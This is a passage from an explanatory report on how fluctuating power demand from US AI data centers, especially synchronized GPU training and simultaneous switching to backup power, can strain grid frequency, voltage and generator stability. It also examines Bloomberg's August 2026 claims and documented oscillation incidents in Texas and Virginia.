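# Grid stability risks from fluctuating AI data center demand in the United States

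## How power grids stay in balance and why AI data centers strain them

An electric grid is stable if it returns to normal operation after a disturbance, such as a lightning strike on a line or the sudden shutdown of a power plant. AI data centers, which are buildings or campuses of servers that companies use mainly to train or run AI models, add two kinds of disturbance for US grid engineers to plan for. A single site's demand can rise and fall by tens of megawatts every few seconds. Many sites can also switch from the grid to batteries and backup generators almost simultaneously when voltage briefly dips. In August 2026, Bloomberg reported that rapid swings in demand were damaging equipment inside AI data centers and could destabilize US power grids.

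A megawatt is a million watts, roughly the average draw of 800 American homes, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. Many older data centers draw less than 30 megawatts, while Meta plans a 2-gigawatt training site in Louisiana. Both data center figures come from *Characteristics and Risks of Emerging Large Loads*, a July 2025 white paper by an industry task force, which Eubanks (2025) submitted to Missouri's utility regulator in *Corrected Surrebuttal Testimony*. The new sites also cluster in the same areas, are built quickly, and draw their power through electronics rather than motors, according to *Introduction to the Large Loads Task Force, Data Needs, and Flexibility* (2026) by ESIG, an association of grid engineers.

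The task force belongs to NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes and enforces reliability standards for the bulk power system, meaning the high-voltage lines, large power plants and controls that supply local networks. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, FERC, oversees NERC and approves its standards. Separate operators run the grids from hour to hour. PJM covers 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, including Northern Virginia, which has the highest concentration of data centers in the world. ERCOT covers most of Texas. PJM's territory is part of the Eastern Interconnection, a single grid that covers most of the country east of the Rocky Mountains, while the ERCOT grid is electrically separate and far smaller.

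### Frequency and voltage

Power lines store almost no energy, so generators have to produce at every moment what customers consume. The large generators of an interconnection all turn in step, and in the United States they produce alternating current that completes 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz). When demand exceeds generation, the missing energy comes from the generators' rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls everywhere on the interconnection. When generation exceeds demand, they speed up and the frequency rises. Frequency therefore shows whether supply matches demand, and operators try to keep it very close to 60 Hz.

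Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current through a line, varies more locally than frequency does. It can sag in one county and stay normal in the next. Operators control it with equipment spread around the network, such as capacitor banks, which they connect to raise voltage and disconnect when it climbs too high. A large, sudden change in demand disturbs voltage nearby even when it barely changes the frequency of the whole interconnection.

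### Inertia, reserves and the first few seconds

A heavy spinning generator stores energy in its rotation. NREL's *Inertia and the Power Grid*, a fact sheet from a federal energy laboratory, calls this stored energy inertia and explains that it can replace the output of a failed power plant for a few seconds, long enough for the controls at other plants to respond. A generator's inertia constant, H, is the number of seconds for which it could deliver its full rated output from its rotation alone. ERCOT's *Inertia* (2018, last revised December 2024) gives values of 3.8 to 5.1 seconds for nuclear units in Texas and 2.4 to 5.2 seconds for coal units. Wind, solar and batteries count as zero because they connect through electronics rather than through a machine that turns in step with the grid.

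The stored energy determines how fast frequency moves when supply and demand come apart. Generators with a combined capacity S and an average inertia constant H hold an energy of H × S at the nominal frequency f₀. Rotational energy grows with the square of speed, so a 1 percent change in frequency takes about 2 percent of that energy. For an imbalance ΔP (generation minus demand), the initial rate of change of frequency is then

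$$\text{rate of change of frequency} = \frac{f_0 \times \Delta P}{2 \times H \times S}$$

*Inertia Adequacy in Transient Stability Models for Synthetic Electric Grids* (2022) presents this as a zero-order model, which treats an entire grid as one generator and leaves out the network.

If 1.5 gigawatts of demand vanish from a grid with 400 gigawatts of generators running and an H of 4 seconds, frequency starts to rise at 60 × 1.5 ÷ (2 × 4 × 400), or about 0.03 Hz per second. Those grid figures are round numbers meant to suggest the scale of the Eastern Interconnection. The actual 2024 low for energy stored on the Texas grid was 130 gigawatt-seconds, at 3 a.m. on March 29, which is what 32.5 gigawatts of generators with the same H would hold. With that little stored energy, the same loss of demand would make frequency start to rise at 60 × 1.5 ÷ (2 × 4 × 32.5), or about 0.35 Hz per second,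 twelve times as fast.

This slope holds only for a moment. Once frequency has moved far enough, devices called governors adjust the power of the turbines, and operators keep reserves for the same purpose: plants that can raise or lower their output, batteries, and customers who have agreed to switch off. *Measurement-Based Assessment of Decadal Inertia and Primary Frequency Response Trends* (Dulal, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two stages. Inertia sets the speed of the first movement, and primary frequency response stops it. The peak change in frequency therefore depends on both, and real grids differ by less than the formula would suggest. A loss of about 1,500 megawatts of demand raised frequency by about 0.05 Hz in the Eastern Interconnection, and the NERC white paper gives about 0.235 Hz for a loss of similar size in Texas, roughly five times as much.

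ERCOT's planning for a sudden loss of generation shows how little time a grid can have to respond. ERCOT prepares to lose its two largest generating units at once, a total of 2,805 megawatts. As frequency falls, relays first disconnect large customers that are paid to be cut off. These relays trip at 59.7 Hz or slightly above and take 0.416 seconds to act. If frequency reaches 59.3 Hz, other relays start to cut off ordinary customers. In ERCOT's simulations, frequency fell from 59.7 to 59.3 Hz in 0.416 seconds when the grid held 99 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy, so ERCOT treats 100 as its minimum. The formula gives a slightly slower fall of 0.47 seconds. One likely reason is that it ignores the energy stored in the lost units, which the grid also loses. The lowest level ERCOT had recorded by the end of 2024 was 109 gigawatt-seconds, in March 2021.

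Dulal and colleagues estimated inertia on the Eastern Interconnection from frequency measurements taken during power plant failures between 2013 and 2025. They found that it varied strongly by season but did not steadily decline, even as wind and solar power spread. The response of governors and loads, which follows the inertial response, generally grew stronger until the early 2020s. New gas plants seem to have offset part of the loss from retiring coal plants. In the East, concern about data centers therefore has to be based on their own size and behavior.

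### Faults and ride-through

A fault is a short circuit, a broken wire or a similar failure. It lowers voltage across the surrounding area until protective relays detect it and open circuit breakers on either side, normally within a fraction of a second. Many faults on overhead lines, such as those caused by lightning jumping across an insulator, clear once the current stops, so utilities let the breakers close again automatically after a short pause. If the fault is still there, voltage dips again and the breakers reopen. One failure can therefore cause several dips within a minute or two for customers near the damaged line, even when all the grid equipment works as designed.

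Most household appliances at worst flicker during such a dip. *Digital Assurance for Large Load Growth* (Idaho National Laboratory, 2026) defines ride-through as remaining connected during brief disturbances in power quality. Power plants have to meet ride-through requirements because a plant that disconnects during a fault makes the fault worse. Data center owners have instead had an incentive to disconnect, because their business depends on uptime and a short interruption can crash a server. They install uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), battery-backed equipment that takes over when grid voltage leaves its accepted range. If the trouble continues, backup generators start. According to the NERC white paper, controls at some facilities may also move the site to backup power after three voltage disturbances within a minute.

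For any one owner this is sensible engineering. The grid operator sees demand disappear, without a single utility breaker having opened at the site.

Many AI training sites have no UPS on their computing equipment. Industry experts told NERC's task force that operators of such sites commonly save their work at intervals and restart from the last saved point after an interruption. Servers at these sites do not switch to batteries, but they may stop, and the grid then loses their demand too.

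### Why surplus power is dangerous

A sudden loss of customers can threaten a grid just as a sudden loss of power plants can, because it creates an equally large imbalance between supply and demand. Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors* reports that NERC has compared a simultaneous disconnection of 1,500 megawatts of data centers to a large nuclear plant suddenly coming online.

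Surplus power makes the generators speed up, which can damage them, so protection systems disconnect them if frequency rises too far. This removes the surplus, but the systems are designed to protect the generators rather than balance the grid, so they may disconnect too much generation, or generation in the wrong place. Lines can then overload, voltage can move outside its safe range, and the surplus can become a shortage. Each protective action takes more equipment out of service, and this chain, called a cascade, is how a local failure becomes a regional blackout.

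A sudden loss of data center demand can also endanger individual generators, even without an extreme grid frequency. During a fault, nearby generators speed up because low voltage limits the power they can deliver while their turbines keep driving them. Once breakers clear the fault, customer demand helps slow the generators. If a gigawatt of data centers has disconnected in the meantime, this slowing effect is weaker, and a generator can fall out of step with the rest of the grid. Its protection system must then disconnect it immediately to prevent serious damage. The NERC white paper includes a simulation in which several generators fall out of step within seconds of a nearby data center's disconnection, but it reports no such event in the field.

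Voltage also rises, because the equipment that supported it under heavy demand is still connected. The power that the data centers no longer take flows to customers farther away, over lines that may have a limit on how much they can safely carry. Coal, gas and nuclear plants are also hard to run below a minimum output, which limits how far they can cut generation when demand drops.

### Why AI training makes demand swing

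These problems are not unique to AI. The power demand of steel mills' arc furnaces has always fluctuated sharply, and any data center with sensitive uninterruptible power supply (UPS) settings can disconnect from the grid. AI training adds regular rises and falls in demand because of how the work is divided.

Companies train large AI models on thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, and a single job can use more than a hundred thousand of them. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, describes how training proceeds in rounds. In each round, every GPU runs its share of a small batch of data through the model to get predictions, then works backward from the errors to calculate how the model's internal numbers should change. The GPUs do this separately,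 each drawing close to its maximum power. They then exchange and combine their results, because all copies of the model have to remain identical, and none can start the next round until the exchange is complete. During the exchange, the arithmetic circuits have little to do, and each chip's power draw can fall close to its idle level before all the GPUs start computing again together.

A round can last from less than a second to tens of seconds, depending on the job. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites GPU studies in which the high-power phase takes up 55 to 80 percent of the round. In a two-second round, demand would therefore be low for 0.4 to 0.9 seconds.

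Training also involves longer pauses. The job periodically stops to save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state, so that a breakdown does not erase weeks of work. Breakdowns are common at this scale, and one failed chip or stalled connection can hold up all the other chips. *EasyRider* (2026), which describes a hardware remedy, reports that such interruptions occur every few minutes, often without warning.

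The swings reach the grid because they add up instead of cancelling out. If the power draw of 100,000 chips moves up and down by 500 watts per chip, the total typically swings by about 0.16 megawatts when the chips move independently, because the sum of random movements grows only with the square root of their number, but by 50 megawatts when they move in lockstep. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) locates the problem in sites where one training job occupies most of the GPUs. Programmers can shorten the pause by overlapping some of the exchange with computation, but in most jobs it remains substantial. Methods that let each GPU run ahead on its own would avoid the pause, but the model would learn somewhat less well or less reliably.

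Estimates of the swing at a site's connection to the grid vary widely. *EasyRider* says that large clusters may shed 80 to 95 percent of their load in fractions of a second. That is probably the upper end, at least for the pause in an ordinary training round, because cooling plant and other equipment do not switch off with every exchange of results. Choukse and colleagues describe swings of tens of megawatts within one data center as an extreme case. The NERC white paper includes a recording from a 50-megawatt block of a 200-megawatt training site, where demand at its fastest moved by nearly half the block's rated value in a quarter of a second. The same paper reports that demand at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis could change by 35 to 70 megawatts or more within a minute as training started and stopped. A GPU can change its power in microseconds, but its power supply evens out the current.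 *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) puts the fastest ramp of a whole facility at roughly 50 milliseconds, or three cycles of the grid's current, which is still too quick for any turbine to follow.

In an ordinary cloud data center, total demand changes gradually over minutes or hours, because the site runs tens or hundreds of millions of small jobs for unrelated customers and its control software staggers their starts. Serving a finished model, called inference, uses much the same chips as training, but the task force did not find training's rapid ramps in the inference methods of 2025. Requests arrive from many users at different moments, and the chips do not all have to pause together to exchange data. Shifting the industry's electricity use from training to inference would therefore reduce the swings in demand, but it would not improve ride-through.

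### Power swings and load loss

A power swing is a rapid rise or fall in the demand of a site that stays connected. Load loss is a sudden drop in grid demand when customers disconnect or switch to backup power, which PJM calls a load transfer. News reports tend to call both "fluctuating demand", but they have different causes and threaten different parts of the grid.

Swings in a data center's demand start inside the site and can happen even when the grid is working normally. Large, slow swings use up reserves. The white paper shows one North American data center dropping from about 450 megawatts to about 40 in 36 seconds, or more than 11 megawatts per second. NVIDIA, which sells hardware features for smoothing its chips' demand, says power plants can need 1 to 90 minutes to follow a sudden increase. Governors and batteries respond much faster, but operators hold a limited amount of that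 fast response, and a load that keeps changing can exhaust it.

When the swings repeat at a regular pace, they become a forced oscillation, a rise and fall that an outside source imposes on the grid. Its frequency matters as much as its size. Below about 1 Hz, an oscillation can disturb the flow of power between distant regions. Between 1 and 2.5 Hz, it can make neighboring generators work against each other. Turbine shafts twist at frequencies from about 7 Hz upward, and a load that pulses at one of those frequencies can fatigue the metal. Chatterjee's *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* divides the range similarly, with long-distance flows at 0.1 to 1 Hz and shafts somewhere within 5 to 59 Hz. The training job that Choukse and colleagues recorded had most of its fluctuation between 0.2 and 3 Hz. That overlaps the ranges for regional flows and neighboring generators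 and is below the range they give for shafts, so the basic rhythm of training seems to threaten transmission more directly than turbines. The power electronics in the building can still cause faster oscillations. Swings at any frequency can also make nearby lights flicker, which the task force counted among its low-priority risks.

Load loss usually starts with a minor fault outside the site. Demand falls once, and the size of the drop depends on how many sites react to the same voltage dip in the same way. The effect on frequency reaches the whole interconnection. *Large Load Risk*, from Texas RE, NERC's regional body in Texas, described a rapid frequency spike across the Eastern Interconnection after data centers in Northern Virginia moved to backup power on July 22, 2026. The effects on voltage and generator stability are mainly local. Data centers that don't run AI can drop off the grid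 just as abruptly, but AI adds to the risk mainly by increasing the amount of computational load (NERC's term for demand from servers, storage and networking hardware of every kind) that depends on the same few transmission lines.

In 2025, the task force placed ride-through, voltage stability, the ability of generators to stay in step, and oscillations in its highest risk class. It placed frequency stability one class lower.

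## What Bloomberg reported in August 2026

Malik's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026), published by Bloomberg on August 6, is mainly about broken equipment and lost revenue, with only a few paragraphs on the grid. Malik interviewed more than three dozen power experts in the United States and Europe, including power suppliers, data center developers, grid operators, utilities, investors, insurers and regulators. Almost all said the physical stress on the data centers was evident. The article reports no similar agreement about the grid, and its claims about the grid have a much narrower basis.

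| Claim | Basis | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| A one-gigawatt site is equivalent to a city the size of Boston, and half of that can flicker on and off every few seconds | Shannon Miller, founder and president of Mainspring Energy | Power swings |
| Some planned campuses are more than five times bigger and would use nearly as much power on average as New York City | No named source | Size |
| Demand can briefly reach 50 percent above design capacity | Drew Baglino, founder of Heron Power Electronics | Power swings |
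| Uncorrected fluctuations could lead to blackouts | Sreemant Roy, a power-quality expert at Schneider Electric | Power swings |
| Data centers can cause subsynchronous oscillations that damage equipment elsewhere on the network | Sreemant Roy | Power swings |
| Data centers are one of the greatest risks to grid stability | NERC warnings and alerts | Largely load loss |
| About three quarters of the load models for more than 33 gigawatts of data centers are inadequate | A NERC report from September 2025 | Both |

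Malik cites no recording of a data center's power demand for any of these claims. Miller, Baglino and Roy work for companies with a commercial interest in the problem. Mainspring works on microgrids (small local power networks) for industrial and data center customers. Heron is developing equipment to manage power fluctuations for NVIDIA's next generation of servers, and Schneider Electric sells electrical equipment to data centers. Two other speakers run companies that sell remedies. Jon Parrella's Terraflow Energy develops energy storage, and Andrew Cunningham's GeoPura provides hydrogen for fuel cells that smooth a site's power flows.

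These people see the problem up close, so their interest is a reason to look for measurements rather than to dismiss what they say. But Malik quotes nobody by name from a utility or grid operator, which is a weakness because they would see the effects on the grid.

### The Boston and New York comparisons

A data center drawing one gigawatt would use about 30 percent more power than Boston does on average, but only a little over half of what the city uses at its summer peak. According to the Boston Redevelopment Authority's *Boston Community Energy Study* (2016), utilities reported annual electricity use of 6,687 gigawatt-hours in the city, an average of about 0.76 gigawatts. The study puts the summer peak at 1.8 gigawatts.

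The average is more reliable than the peak because it comes from utility data, while the peak comes from a simulation. *Modeling Boston* (Cerezo Davila, Reinhart and Bemis, 2016) sorted about 92,000 buildings into types by use and age and simulated each building's hourly energy demand. The results tended to be high. Energy use per square meter was above the national average for all twelve building uses, perhaps partly because the simulation assumed that no pre-1950 buildings had been renovated. Simulated annual electricity use was 6 percent above the utilities' figure, and the city had no hourly data to check the peak against.

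Regional demand also suggests a somewhat lower peak for Boston. ISO New England's *Grid remains reliable as June heat wave brings highest peak* (2025) reports that New England's demand reached 26,024 megawatts on June 24, 2025, the highest level since 2013. Boston had more than 711,000 residents in 2024, according to the City of Boston's *Boston's Carbon Emissions*, out of roughly 15 million in the region, so its share by population would be about 1.2 gigawatts. Offices, hospitals and commuters probably push the real figure higher, so the city's peak may well be between 1.2 and 1.8 gigawatts.

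The utility figures are about ten years old. Boston has grown since then, but the city says efficiency measures have offset much of its recent growth. Miller's comparison is reasonable for the city, though not for the much larger metropolitan area.

Swings in a data center's demand matter more for the grid than the size of that demand. The swing Miller described, half of a gigawatt, is 500 megawatts, or about two-thirds of Boston's average demand. A site's demand could plausibly swing by half, since the NERC white paper's recording from a 50-megawatt block of a training site shows a swing of nearly that share. But Miller's swing would be about twenty times as large in megawatts, and the article offers no evidence that demand across a whole gigawatt site rises and falls together. Choukse and colleagues treated swings of even tens of megawatts as an extreme case.

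A single 500-megawatt swing would barely move the frequency of the larger US grids. Scaling proportionally from past losses of about 1,500 megawatts, the shift would be less than 0.02 Hz in the Eastern Interconnection and about 0.08 Hz in Texas, well short of the 0.3 Hz fall at which ERCOT's first relays disconnect customers. A forced oscillation or a nearby voltage disturbance is a greater concern.

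The New York comparison uses average demand and involves campuses that companies have only planned. Averages make a data center look larger next to a city, because a city's demand falls at night and in mild weather while a data center runs around the clock. Boston's simulated peak is more than twice its average. A campus that matched New York's average demand would probably still draw far less than the city does on a hot afternoon.

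### Peaks above design capacity

Baglino told Malik that "a 1 gigawatt facility may use 1.5 gigawatts for a split second". This claim is harder to check because the article does not specify whether the peak would occur at the chips, the servers' power supplies or the site's grid connection.

The location matters because the servers' power supplies would largely smooth out a surge lasting a few milliseconds before it reached the connection, but a surge lasting a few tenths of a second could get through.

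A peak 50 percent above design demand at the grid connection would also require the chips to exceed their design demand by more than 50 percent, since pumps and fans do not surge with them. If computing equipment accounts for 80 percent of a site's design demand and everything else stays constant, it would all have to draw about 63 percent more than its design level at the same moment. That seems unlikely to happen routinely at a large site, though a short surge in one part of a building is more plausible.

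If such peaks reach the grid, they create a planning problem as well as a stability problem. A utility that planned for a one-gigawatt customer would be prepared for only two-thirds of the customer's actual peak demand.

### Blackouts and subsynchronous oscillations

Roy made the article's most serious claim, that fluctuating loads cause grid instability and can lead, "if not corrected", to "potential blackouts or power outages". Malik does not report any blackout caused by a data center's power swings.

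Roy was particularly concerned about subsynchronous oscillation, which occurs below the grid's 60 Hz frequency and can twist turbine shafts. The normal power swings of AI training seem too slow to cause this, so Roy may have been warning about a data center's power electronics rather than the synchronized chips that Malik describes earlier in the article.

SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on chips and data centers, had already argued that fluctuating power demand from AI training could put the grid at risk of blackouts. It used the Texas freeze of 2021 to show how little frequency deviation a grid can tolerate. Frequency fell below 59.4 Hz, and nine minutes below that level would have set off protective breakers and a blackout lasting days. But that emergency began with a prolonged shortage of generation in extreme cold, so it illustrates the grid's limits better than the effect of demand that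 rises and falls every few seconds.

Some opponents of restrictions on data centers also accept that the swings are real. *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, lists sharper power spikes among the real physical stresses that critics have identified, and recommends technical and operational remedies instead of bans or caps. There is more disagreement about how much harm the swings can do beyond the site.

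### The NERC warnings

NERC's warnings only partly support Roy's concern about oscillations, though a reader could easily take them as confirmation because Malik turns to NERC directly after Roy's remarks. NERC's task force ranked oscillations among the highest risks, but the warnings have largely concerned load loss, which smoother demand from AI training would do little to prevent.

Grid planners use load models to simulate how a data center will behave during a disturbance. About three quarters of the models were found to be inadequate. Poor models make both swings and disconnections hard to predict, but they are not evidence that a particular site is dangerous. Malik also mentions NERC's Level 3 alert, which required responses by August 3, three days before the article appeared.

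The article doesn't mention the large load loss in Northern Virginia two weeks earlier, on July 22. Lights flickered in homes from Washington, DC, to Chicago during that event, 404 Media reported. Malik writes that demand equivalent to that of towns or even cities can appear and disappear within seconds, but that passage is about repeated shocks to equipment, not sites switching to backup power.

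### Equipment damage

The evidence of damage on site is more concrete, although much of it comes from anonymous sources. Several interviewees said that cranks had broken off small gas engines that generate power at data centers. One unnamed person said that gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis had developed cracks, and that the site had batteries to reduce the strain. Cunningham said that turbines had also cracked at much smaller data centers in the United Kingdom. The Uptime Institute, which advises data centers on reliability, and others who work with operators said that some batteries meant to smooth out the swings had needed replacement within months or even weeks. Jennifer Scanlon, chief executive of the testing company UL Solutions, warned that cracks and wear can lead to arc flashes, in which current jumps between conductors, and that these could damage AI chips. A person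 involved in financing data centers said that some were running only about 80 percent of the time, which would mean about 73 days offline a year. Malik also lists cooling systems among the equipment that fails early, but gives no specific case. The article doesn't give failure rates, so the damage could be common or confined to a few badly designed sites.

Damage to a site's own generators is weak evidence about the wider grid, because a few machines may have to absorb the whole swing in demand. Suppose a site runs entirely on 500 megawatts of generators with an inertia constant of 4 seconds, and its demand suddenly drops by 50 megawatts. Frequency would start to rise at 60 × 50 ÷ (2 × 4 × 500), or 0.75 Hz per second. On a grid with 400 gigawatts of similar generators, the same drop would make frequency rise 1/800 as fast. A power plant close to a data center absorbs a larger share of each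 swing than a distant one, so the damage is more relevant to nearby plants than to a whole interconnection.

One of the article's main examples of disruption also has little to do with the public grid. Chris James, chief executive of the developer Joulent, said extra engineering time had delayed the start of power delivery at a 2.67-gigawatt campus in West Texas from 2027 to 2028. Chevron (2026) had announced in June that the plant there would supply dedicated electricity to a Microsoft data center beside it. Lee reported in *Chevron inks deal to power Microsoft data center in Texas* (2026) that the plant would not connect to the grid at first.

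### Replies and later changes

SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, did not respond to Malik's requests for comment. Dion Harris, who directs infrastructure work at NVIDIA, said the company began working more closely with power experts when it developed its Blackwell chips, first released in 2024, and was trying to make its deployments smoother. In the article, he neither confirms nor disputes the figures from Miller and Baglino.

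In the August 6 version of the West Texas passage, the extra engineering time was meant to achieve the 99.999 percent reliability that Microsoft required, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, ran a version on August 13 that omits Microsoft and the reliability figure. That version keeps the delay and adds a later statement by James that a site's load, generation, storage, controls and grid connection all affect one another. There is no correction notice, so the reason for the change is unclear. The claims about the grid and the damage at Colossus stayed the same.

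*AI-Induced Power Fluctuations Damage Data Center Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in an OECD database, classifies the events as an AI incident because of the equipment damage and lists grid instability only as a potential risk. An AI system wrote the entry from news coverage, and it adds no new evidence to Bloomberg's report about either the damage or the risk to the grid.

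## Power oscillations traced to data centers in Texas and Virginia

In October 2024, a subsynchronous oscillation of the kind Sreemant Roy warns about was recorded at a large cryptocurrency mining site in Texas. The power flowing to the site rose and fell about 23 times a second, which is within the range that can twist turbine shafts. The likely cause was the control of the site's power supplies rather than fluctuations in its computing. Engineers at Dominion Energy, Virginia's largest utility, have traced one oscillation to a data center's unstable backup equipment and another to a site whose demand kept rising and falling.

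| Place and date | Frequency | Size, peak to peak | Cause | Type of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, June 2022 | 14.6 to 14.8 Hz | About 4 percent of local voltage | Unstable UPS controls | Not reported |
| Texas, October 2024 | About 23 Hz | About 50 megawatts | Probably power supply controls | Cryptocurrency mining |
| Virginia, July 2025 | 0.4 Hz | 10 to 15 megawatts | Cycling of the site's own demand | Not reported |

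A data center can produce power oscillations in two ways. First, its computing workload can vary cyclically, as in AI training, making its power demand rise and fall with the software. Second, the electronics that feed the servers can become unstable, even when the workload is steady. The electronics' controls measure voltage and adjust the current drawn, but that current also changes the voltage, so a slightly late correction can make the next error larger.

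### The 23 Hz oscillation in Texas

On July 24, 2024, ERCOT saw oscillations of about 40 megawatts in the readings from a large load, according to *Reliability Issues Observed with Large Loads*, a presentation by ERCOT engineer Yazdanpanah. A better-documented episode followed on October 25. Fan, Yazdanpanah and colleagues (2026) report in *Replicating Real-World 23-Hz Oscillations Caused by Large Electronic Loads* that a site had increased its consumption to around 330 megawatts over the previous week. Its power was already oscillating when its demand fell by about 300 megawatts in 24 seconds, with no grid fault beforehand. In tests on November 1, the site's operator found that the oscillation disappeared at lower demand. Recordings from those tests show an oscillation of 50 megawatts from peak to peak at a frequency of 23 Hz.

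ERCOT has described the same incident in its presentations. The date, frequency and size agree, and several of the paper's authors work for ERCOT. The accounts differ on smaller points. Yazdanpanah's slides give the 50-megawatt figure for October 25 itself. *Large Loads and Their Impact on the Grid* (Meier, 2025), another ERCOT presentation, dates the detailed recording to October 28 and the 40-megawatt observation to September. Yazdanpanah gives no frequency for the July oscillation, but it probably came from the same site, because *Large Electronic Load Sub-Synchronous Oscillation (LEL-SSO) Power Variation Challenges and Discussion* (Zhang and Rose, 2026) dates ERCOT's 23 Hz event to July through October 2024.

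Fan and colleagues use the term "large electronic load" in their title, but they call the site a crypto miner facility in describing their simulation. ERCOT's *LFLTF Meeting* (2025), the agenda for a March task force meeting, also lists a talk on a "Crypto Data Center Oscillation Event". The incident is therefore evidence about computational load in general, not a recorded case of AI training disturbing the grid.

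One proposed explanation for the oscillations starts with the power supplies in mining machines and servers. These machines run on direct current, so each power supply converts the grid's alternating current and stores a little energy in a capacitor. If the capacitor's voltage falls, a controller draws more current from the grid, and another circuit synchronizes that current with the grid's voltage. But drawing more current lowers the voltage at the site, so each ampere delivers less power, the capacitor recovers less than it should, and the controller draws still more. Small delays in these steps can turn the corrections into a sustained oscillation.

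The strength of the loop's feedback depends on the square of the current multiplied by the impedance, which is the opposition that current meets between the power supplies and the strong part of the grid. Doubling the current quadruples the feedback, which would explain why the oscillations appeared only at around 320 megawatts. In the paper's simplified model, an oscillation of about 26 Hz continues at full current but dies out at roughly half the current, where the feedback is about a quarter as strong.

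Fan and colleagues then built a more detailed simulation of the whole site by scaling up a model of a one-megawatt mining load. ERCOT and Texas A&M University had checked that model against laboratory tests. With the load at 320 megawatts, the simulated site's power oscillated at about 23 Hz, with a peak-to-peak swing of about 50 megawatts, almost exactly as in the recording. At 240 megawatts, the power was steady.

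The match is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers adjusted the controller settings to obtain it. They cut one setting from 10 to 2.8 and made another about twelve times as strong. With the original values, their simplified model did not oscillate. Neither the site nor its transmission company had submitted a load model that could have shown the real settings. The simplified model also assumes a high impedance, which implies a weak grid connection, but the real site had a strong connection and the recorded grid voltage stayed almost flat. Transformers inside the site may account for part of the difference. The researchers call their explanation "a reasonable speculation", which seems fair.

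Meier attributes the oscillation to old firmware on some of the equipment and says the site had to limit its load until it installed an update. Fan and colleagues report that the oscillation did not return afterward, which supports the general diagnosis.

AI servers also have power supplies that regulate a capacitor's voltage. Fan and colleagues describe a 2017 case in which currents and voltages in Meta's data centers contained unwanted components at 49 and 71 Hz. These are 11 Hz on either side of the grid's 60 Hz, so the site's power would have risen and fallen at 11 Hz. An investigation identified the same kind of voltage control as a major contributor. Meier said the oscillation at the Texas site could have damaged nearby generators, though he did not report any damage. He also said ERCOT was concerned that AI data centers might oscillate in the same way.

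### Unstable backup equipment in Virginia

In June 2022, staff at three Dominion substations noticed flickering. *Understanding the Inception of 14.7 Hz Oscillations Emerging from a Data Center* (Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues, 2025) traces the flickering to a cluster of data centers on a 115-kilovolt network. Four generators at a nearby hydroelectric plant had shut down at 2:05 a.m., which reduced voltage support in the area. The voltage then oscillated for about two hours, until shortly after operators changed the setting of a voltage-control device at 3:58 a.m.

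A separate disturbance helped the researchers reconstruct the events. Voltage in the area dipped briefly once a second, possibly because of the work cycle at a data center, and the dips were deeper for about ten seconds of every minute. Each deeper dip set off a short ringing at 10 to 11 Hz. Before each oscillation, the ringing died out more and more slowly. When it stopped dying out, the frequency jumped to about 14.7 Hz and the oscillation stayed roughly constant in size, probably because the controls kept hitting their built-in limits.

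The data center's owner confirmed that the input stage of its UPS units had caused the oscillation, so this diagnosis is firmer than the one in Texas. The type of computing may not have mattered, since a UPS of that design could have become unstable while supplying any steady load. Mishra and colleagues found the same pattern in several other episodes, some of which began and ended without any noticeable change on the grid. The oscillation had grown stronger from May onward, so engineers watching for it could have had weeks of warning.

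### Swings that looked like instability

Dominion's engineers considered this kind of failure when they investigated another set of power swings in July 2025. A transmission line outage had left several substations dependent on a single 230-kilovolt line. Power on that line swung by 10 to 15 megawatts and repeatedly set off an alarm at 90 percent of the line's thermal limit. The outage seemed to have weakened the grid enough to make some control system unstable.

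*Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) uses measurements from the whole day to show that the 0.4 Hz oscillation was present before the line outage. The oscillation came from one of two connections serving a 100-megawatt data center, and the outage did not change it. It had seemed to start with the outage because it happened to pause shortly before the line went out. The outage only concentrated the power on one line, which made the swings conspicuous.

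The 0.4 Hz swings were not noticeable in the output of the nearest large power plant, which had four combustion turbines with a total capacity of 700 megawatts. Beyond the single line, the fluctuation spread over two large transformers and three other lines, so each carried only a small part of it. This is the best field evidence in the Virginia cases that a grid can absorb a cycling data center without harm. However, the swings were only 10 to 15 megawatts, and a gigawatt site could swing by many times as much.

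The paper does not identify what the site was computing. AI training is a plausible explanation for the 0.4 Hz oscillation, which repeats every 2.5 seconds and fits the training job that Choukse and colleagues recorded. The main frequency was 0.7 Hz from mid-June to early September 2024, and later it was most often 0.2 Hz. The 0.4 Hz oscillation appeared only about a year after the site had started up. A utility that tested such a site only once, when it connected, could miss a frequency that later caused trouble.

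Two sources briefly report other cases. *Open-Source Multi-Fidelity EMT Modeling of Data Center Loads for Power System Studies* (2026) lists a 1 Hz forced oscillation at a data center in the Midwest, and Zhang and Rose list a 1 to 11 Hz event in Dominion's territory. Neither gives enough detail to judge the effect on the grid.

The two mechanisms require different prevention measures. Smoothing the servers' workload would not have fixed the faulty controls in Texas or in Virginia in 2022, and a firmware update for the power supplies would not have stopped a computing job from alternating between high and low demand. The mechanisms can also combine, since a load that pulses once a second can repeatedly trigger a poorly damped control, as the voltage dips did in 2022.

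### How resonance amplifies a small swing

A swing of a few dozen megawatts is small on a grid that carries tens or hundreds of gigawatts, but it can cause a much larger oscillation if it repeats at a frequency at which part of the grid naturally oscillates. Engineers call each of these natural patterns of oscillation a mode.

Some modes involve whole regions. Groups of generators behave a little like heavy weights joined by springs, with transmission lines as the springs. If something pushes one group ahead, power flows along the lines and pulls it back, it overshoots, and the groups swing against each other, typically at 0.1 to 1 Hz. A data center whose demand pulses at the same frequency adds a small push in every cycle, so it can cause large power swings on lines hundreds of miles away. These swings may trip protective equipment or force operators to transfer less power between regions.

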